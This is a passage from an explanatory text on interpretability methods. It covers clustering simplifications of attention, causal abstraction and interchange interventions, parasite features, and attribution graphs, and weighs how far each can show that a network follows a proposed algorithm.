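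Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, ran a test of this kind inside an attention layer. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. To predict the type of the next closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. Its second layer does this by comparing a vector from the current position, called the query, with a vector from each earlier position, called a key. They clustered a sample of the queries and keys with K-means, then replaced each query and key with its nearest centroid before the model computed its attention.

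With 16 query clusters and 16 key clusters, the result is almost a set of rules. Most query clusters corresponded to particular nesting depths, and the nearest key cluster usually had the same depth. For example, the rule for a query at depth four would be to attend to an earlier bracket at depth four. These rules closely resemble an algorithm that people had already written by hand for the task. The result is also much more informative than a list of clusters, because it links each group of queries to the keys they attend to.

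The simplified model matched the original fairly well on new strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect but the simplified model often made different predictions, so anyone who relied on the cluster rules would have underestimated how well the original handled new patterns. The match was also worse on strings nested more than ten deep, where the original got about 75% of its predictions right.

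On unfamiliar patterns, the simplified model tended to attend to a position that was too early and whose depth was wrong by an even number. This suggests that the clusters had kept the difference between odd and even depths but blurred the exact depth. Friedman and colleagues think that simplifications may keep the most prominent features and lose weaker ones that matter for generalisation, which is the bias Lampinen and colleagues described. Including some deeper strings when forming the clusters might also help.

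A different simplification, in which the second layer attended only to the best-matching key, had the opposite fault. It accurately approximated the original model in every test except on the deeper strings, where it did slightly better than the original. A simple set of rules can therefore hide a model's mistakes as well as its abilities.

The researchers found a similar gap in models trained on Java code to predict the next character. For these models, they simplified the queries and keys by keeping only a few directions instead of clustering them. The simplified and original versions agreed more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, but just as often on deeply nested Java as on ordinary Java. Simplifying one attention head especially affected predictions of words that had already appeared in the program. Agreement on those words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.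 All the models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit could make the mismatch worse.

In *Codebook Features* (2023), Alex Tamkin and colleagues avoided the mismatch by changing the network. They fine-tuned transformers with a bottleneck at each layer that replaces a hidden vector with the sum of a few codes from a learned list. Replacing vectors with codes can't distort this network, because it already computes with those codes. In one experiment, the training strings came from a machine with far more states than the network had neurons. The network used distinct codes for the states, and when the researchers switched on the code for another state, the network continued the string as if the machine were in that state.

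They also applied the method to language models with up to 410 million weights and reported only a modest loss in performance. But any loss is a reason not to use such a model in practice. The codes also explain the retrained network, and the original may have worked differently.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

Researchers can also start by writing down an algorithm and then check whether the network follows it. Suppose a network adds three digits, *a* + *b* + *c*. One hypothesis is that it first computes *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. If so, some part of the network should hold the first sum.

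To test this, researchers run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 7. They then repeat the first run, but at the suspected place they insert the values from the second. This is an interchange intervention. If the place holds *a* + *b*, its content changes from 3 to 9, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. Other answers would suggest other contents:

| Answer after the swap | What the place seems to hold |
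|---|---|
| 12 | The sum of the first two digits |
| 13 | The sum of the last two digits |
| 16 | All the information about the answer |
| 6 | Nothing that affects the answer |

The network's answer can match the algorithm's prediction by luck on one pair of sums, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy. This test is much more demanding than removing a concept, because the hypothesis predicts exactly which answer should replace the old one.

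The general theory behind the test is called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers it as a common language for interpretability research and a protection against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. Geiger and colleagues state the central requirement as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here ℒ is the network and ℋ is the algorithm. The map *τ* translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and *ω* translates an intervention *i* on the network into the matching intervention on the algorithm. In the example, changing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating the change and running the algorithm with 9 in place of 3.

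Whether researchers can match an algorithm to a network depends partly on how freely they may choose the translation between the two. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. A pair of circles matches a pair of squares because the objects within each pair are the same. A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. In an earlier study, researchers couldn't match this algorithm to separate groups of neurons until they rotated the space, which means describing the same vectors with a new set of axes.

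A rotation seems harmless, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when the translation can be as complicated as anyone likes. They proved that it can then match *any* algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions. The most important is that no two inputs produce the same hidden vector. A complicated enough translation can then work like a lookup table. It recognises both inputs from their vectors, and picks whatever new vector makes the network give the answer that the algorithm requires. (The proof also assumes that every possible answer can be reached from each layer, that the inputs can be listed one by one, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.)

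Their experiments show that such translations can also be learned in practice. The models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With a complicated translation, a simple algorithm for this task matched Pythia models with random weights almost perfectly, although those models had learned nothing. It also matched trained models that were too small to do the task, though less closely. A high score on this test is therefore not enough to show that a model follows an algorithm.

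One response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations and other linear ones. With these, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly in step with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues say this makes linear maps look right, but that they can't formally justify the intuition. A linear map may also miss something that a model encodes non-linearly.

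Another response is to test the translation on new material. The complicated translation failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. This is a good reply to the lookup-table problem, since a table has no entries for new names. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect translation exists for a given set of inputs, not that anyone could learn it from examples and apply it to other inputs. Geiger and colleagues also think that the question of which translations to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

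Neither response is completely safe. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear translation can make a model appear to take a step that it doesn't. In the paper's hypothetical example, a language model has an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but nothing in the model reads this neuron. Another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

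Suppose the gender neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the verb direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" is then at (−3, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" is at (3, −1). Replacing the first vector's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the second's moves the first vector by (3, 3), to (0, 2). The second coordinate is now positive, so the model continues with "are". The swap created this link between gender and verb, because the diagonal combines a direction that distinguishes the sentences with one that changes the output. The result could be mistaken for evidence that the subject's gender determines the verb.

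The mistake would be easy to notice here, because the unaltered model writes "is" after both sentences. A mistake is harder to notice when the false account predicts the right answers on ordinary inputs. Sutter and colleagues report that a standard search method, restricted to linear maps, found such parasite features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

This result matters for clustering because the first ingredient of a parasite feature is a direction that separates hidden vectors into two clusters. Well-separated clusters are easy to find, and a flexible intervention may connect them to an output they don't normally affect. To guard against this, researchers could move vectors only along the line joining the two clusters, without letting a search procedure add other directions.

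### Tracing steps in a large model

Most of these tests start from a short algorithm proposed in advance. For large language models, researchers often don't know what to propose. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead used attribution graphs to trace the steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the model, built from sparse features like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how strongly each contributed to later features and to the output.

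In one example, the model correctly answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas. The Texas features, combined with features related to capitals, led to features that promote the word "Austin". A more direct path also ran from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both a two-step chain and a shortcut.

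The researchers then tested the middle step in the model itself. They suppressed the Texas features and added California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital that the proposed steps predict. This test is much like swapping the first sum in the arithmetic example.

The method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a token attended to one word instead of another. In the film review, a graph might show that information from "moved" reached the output, but not why the model didn't attend to "thin". The substitute also fails to reproduce some of the model's activity, which appears in the graphs as unexplained error.

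The Texas step in the graph is a group of features. The researchers grouped related features by hand, partly by what the features respond to and partly by their role in the graph. This is still a kind of clustering, but a group's role is part of the evidence for it, and the researchers intervened on the group as a whole.

### Where clusters could be the states

A cluster most naturally corresponds to one *value* of a variable in an algorithm. In the arithmetic example, the first sum is a variable, and 9 is one of its values. Many inputs produce 9, including 4 + 5 and 2 + 7. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines a fibre as the set of all network states that translate to the same value. A cluster can serve as a state in the computation if it matches a fibre, so that every network state in it has the same effect on the next step.

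Clusters of whole vectors will often fail to match the values of a single variable, because one vector can hold several variables at once, as with the place and the complaint in "Alps". If a vector holds both the first sum and the third digit, researchers would first need to use interventions to find the part that holds the sum. They could then look for one cluster for each of the sum's 19 possible values.

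Fibres can also have shapes that no distance-based method would find. Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network that compares two pairs of objects. Suppose each object has a number. For the first pair, one hidden unit computes the first number minus the second, another computes the reverse, and both replace negative results with zero. The pair 7 and 2 gives (5, 0), the pair 2 and 7 gives (0, 5), and two equal numbers give (0, 0). The next layer uses only the sum of the two units, so it treats (5, 0) and (0, 5) identically. But the squared distance between them is 50, while the squared distance from each to (0, 0) is only 25. With two clusters, K-means would group one of the unequal pairs with the equal pair, losing the distinction between equal and unequal pairs that the network's task depends on.

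Clustering may work better on trained networks than on this one. The bracket model's queries did group largely by depth. Engels and colleagues found months and weekdays arranged in circles, and these would make reasonable states, with the steps around the circle as rules. In these cases, researchers had a good idea of the algorithm and could check whether the clusters fitted it.

For the film review, researchers could test the claim that "moved", "touched" and "stirred" form a state by changing the vector for "moved" in "the ending moved me". They would replace the part that separates this cluster from its neighbours with the same part from "touched" in another review. If the claim is right, the model's probabilities and the later vectors that depend on "moved" should hardly change. Using the same part from "bored" instead should make "negative" much more likely. If the model also follows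 a rule of discounting whatever comes before "but", the swap with "bored" should matter less in "The ending moved me, but the plot is thin."
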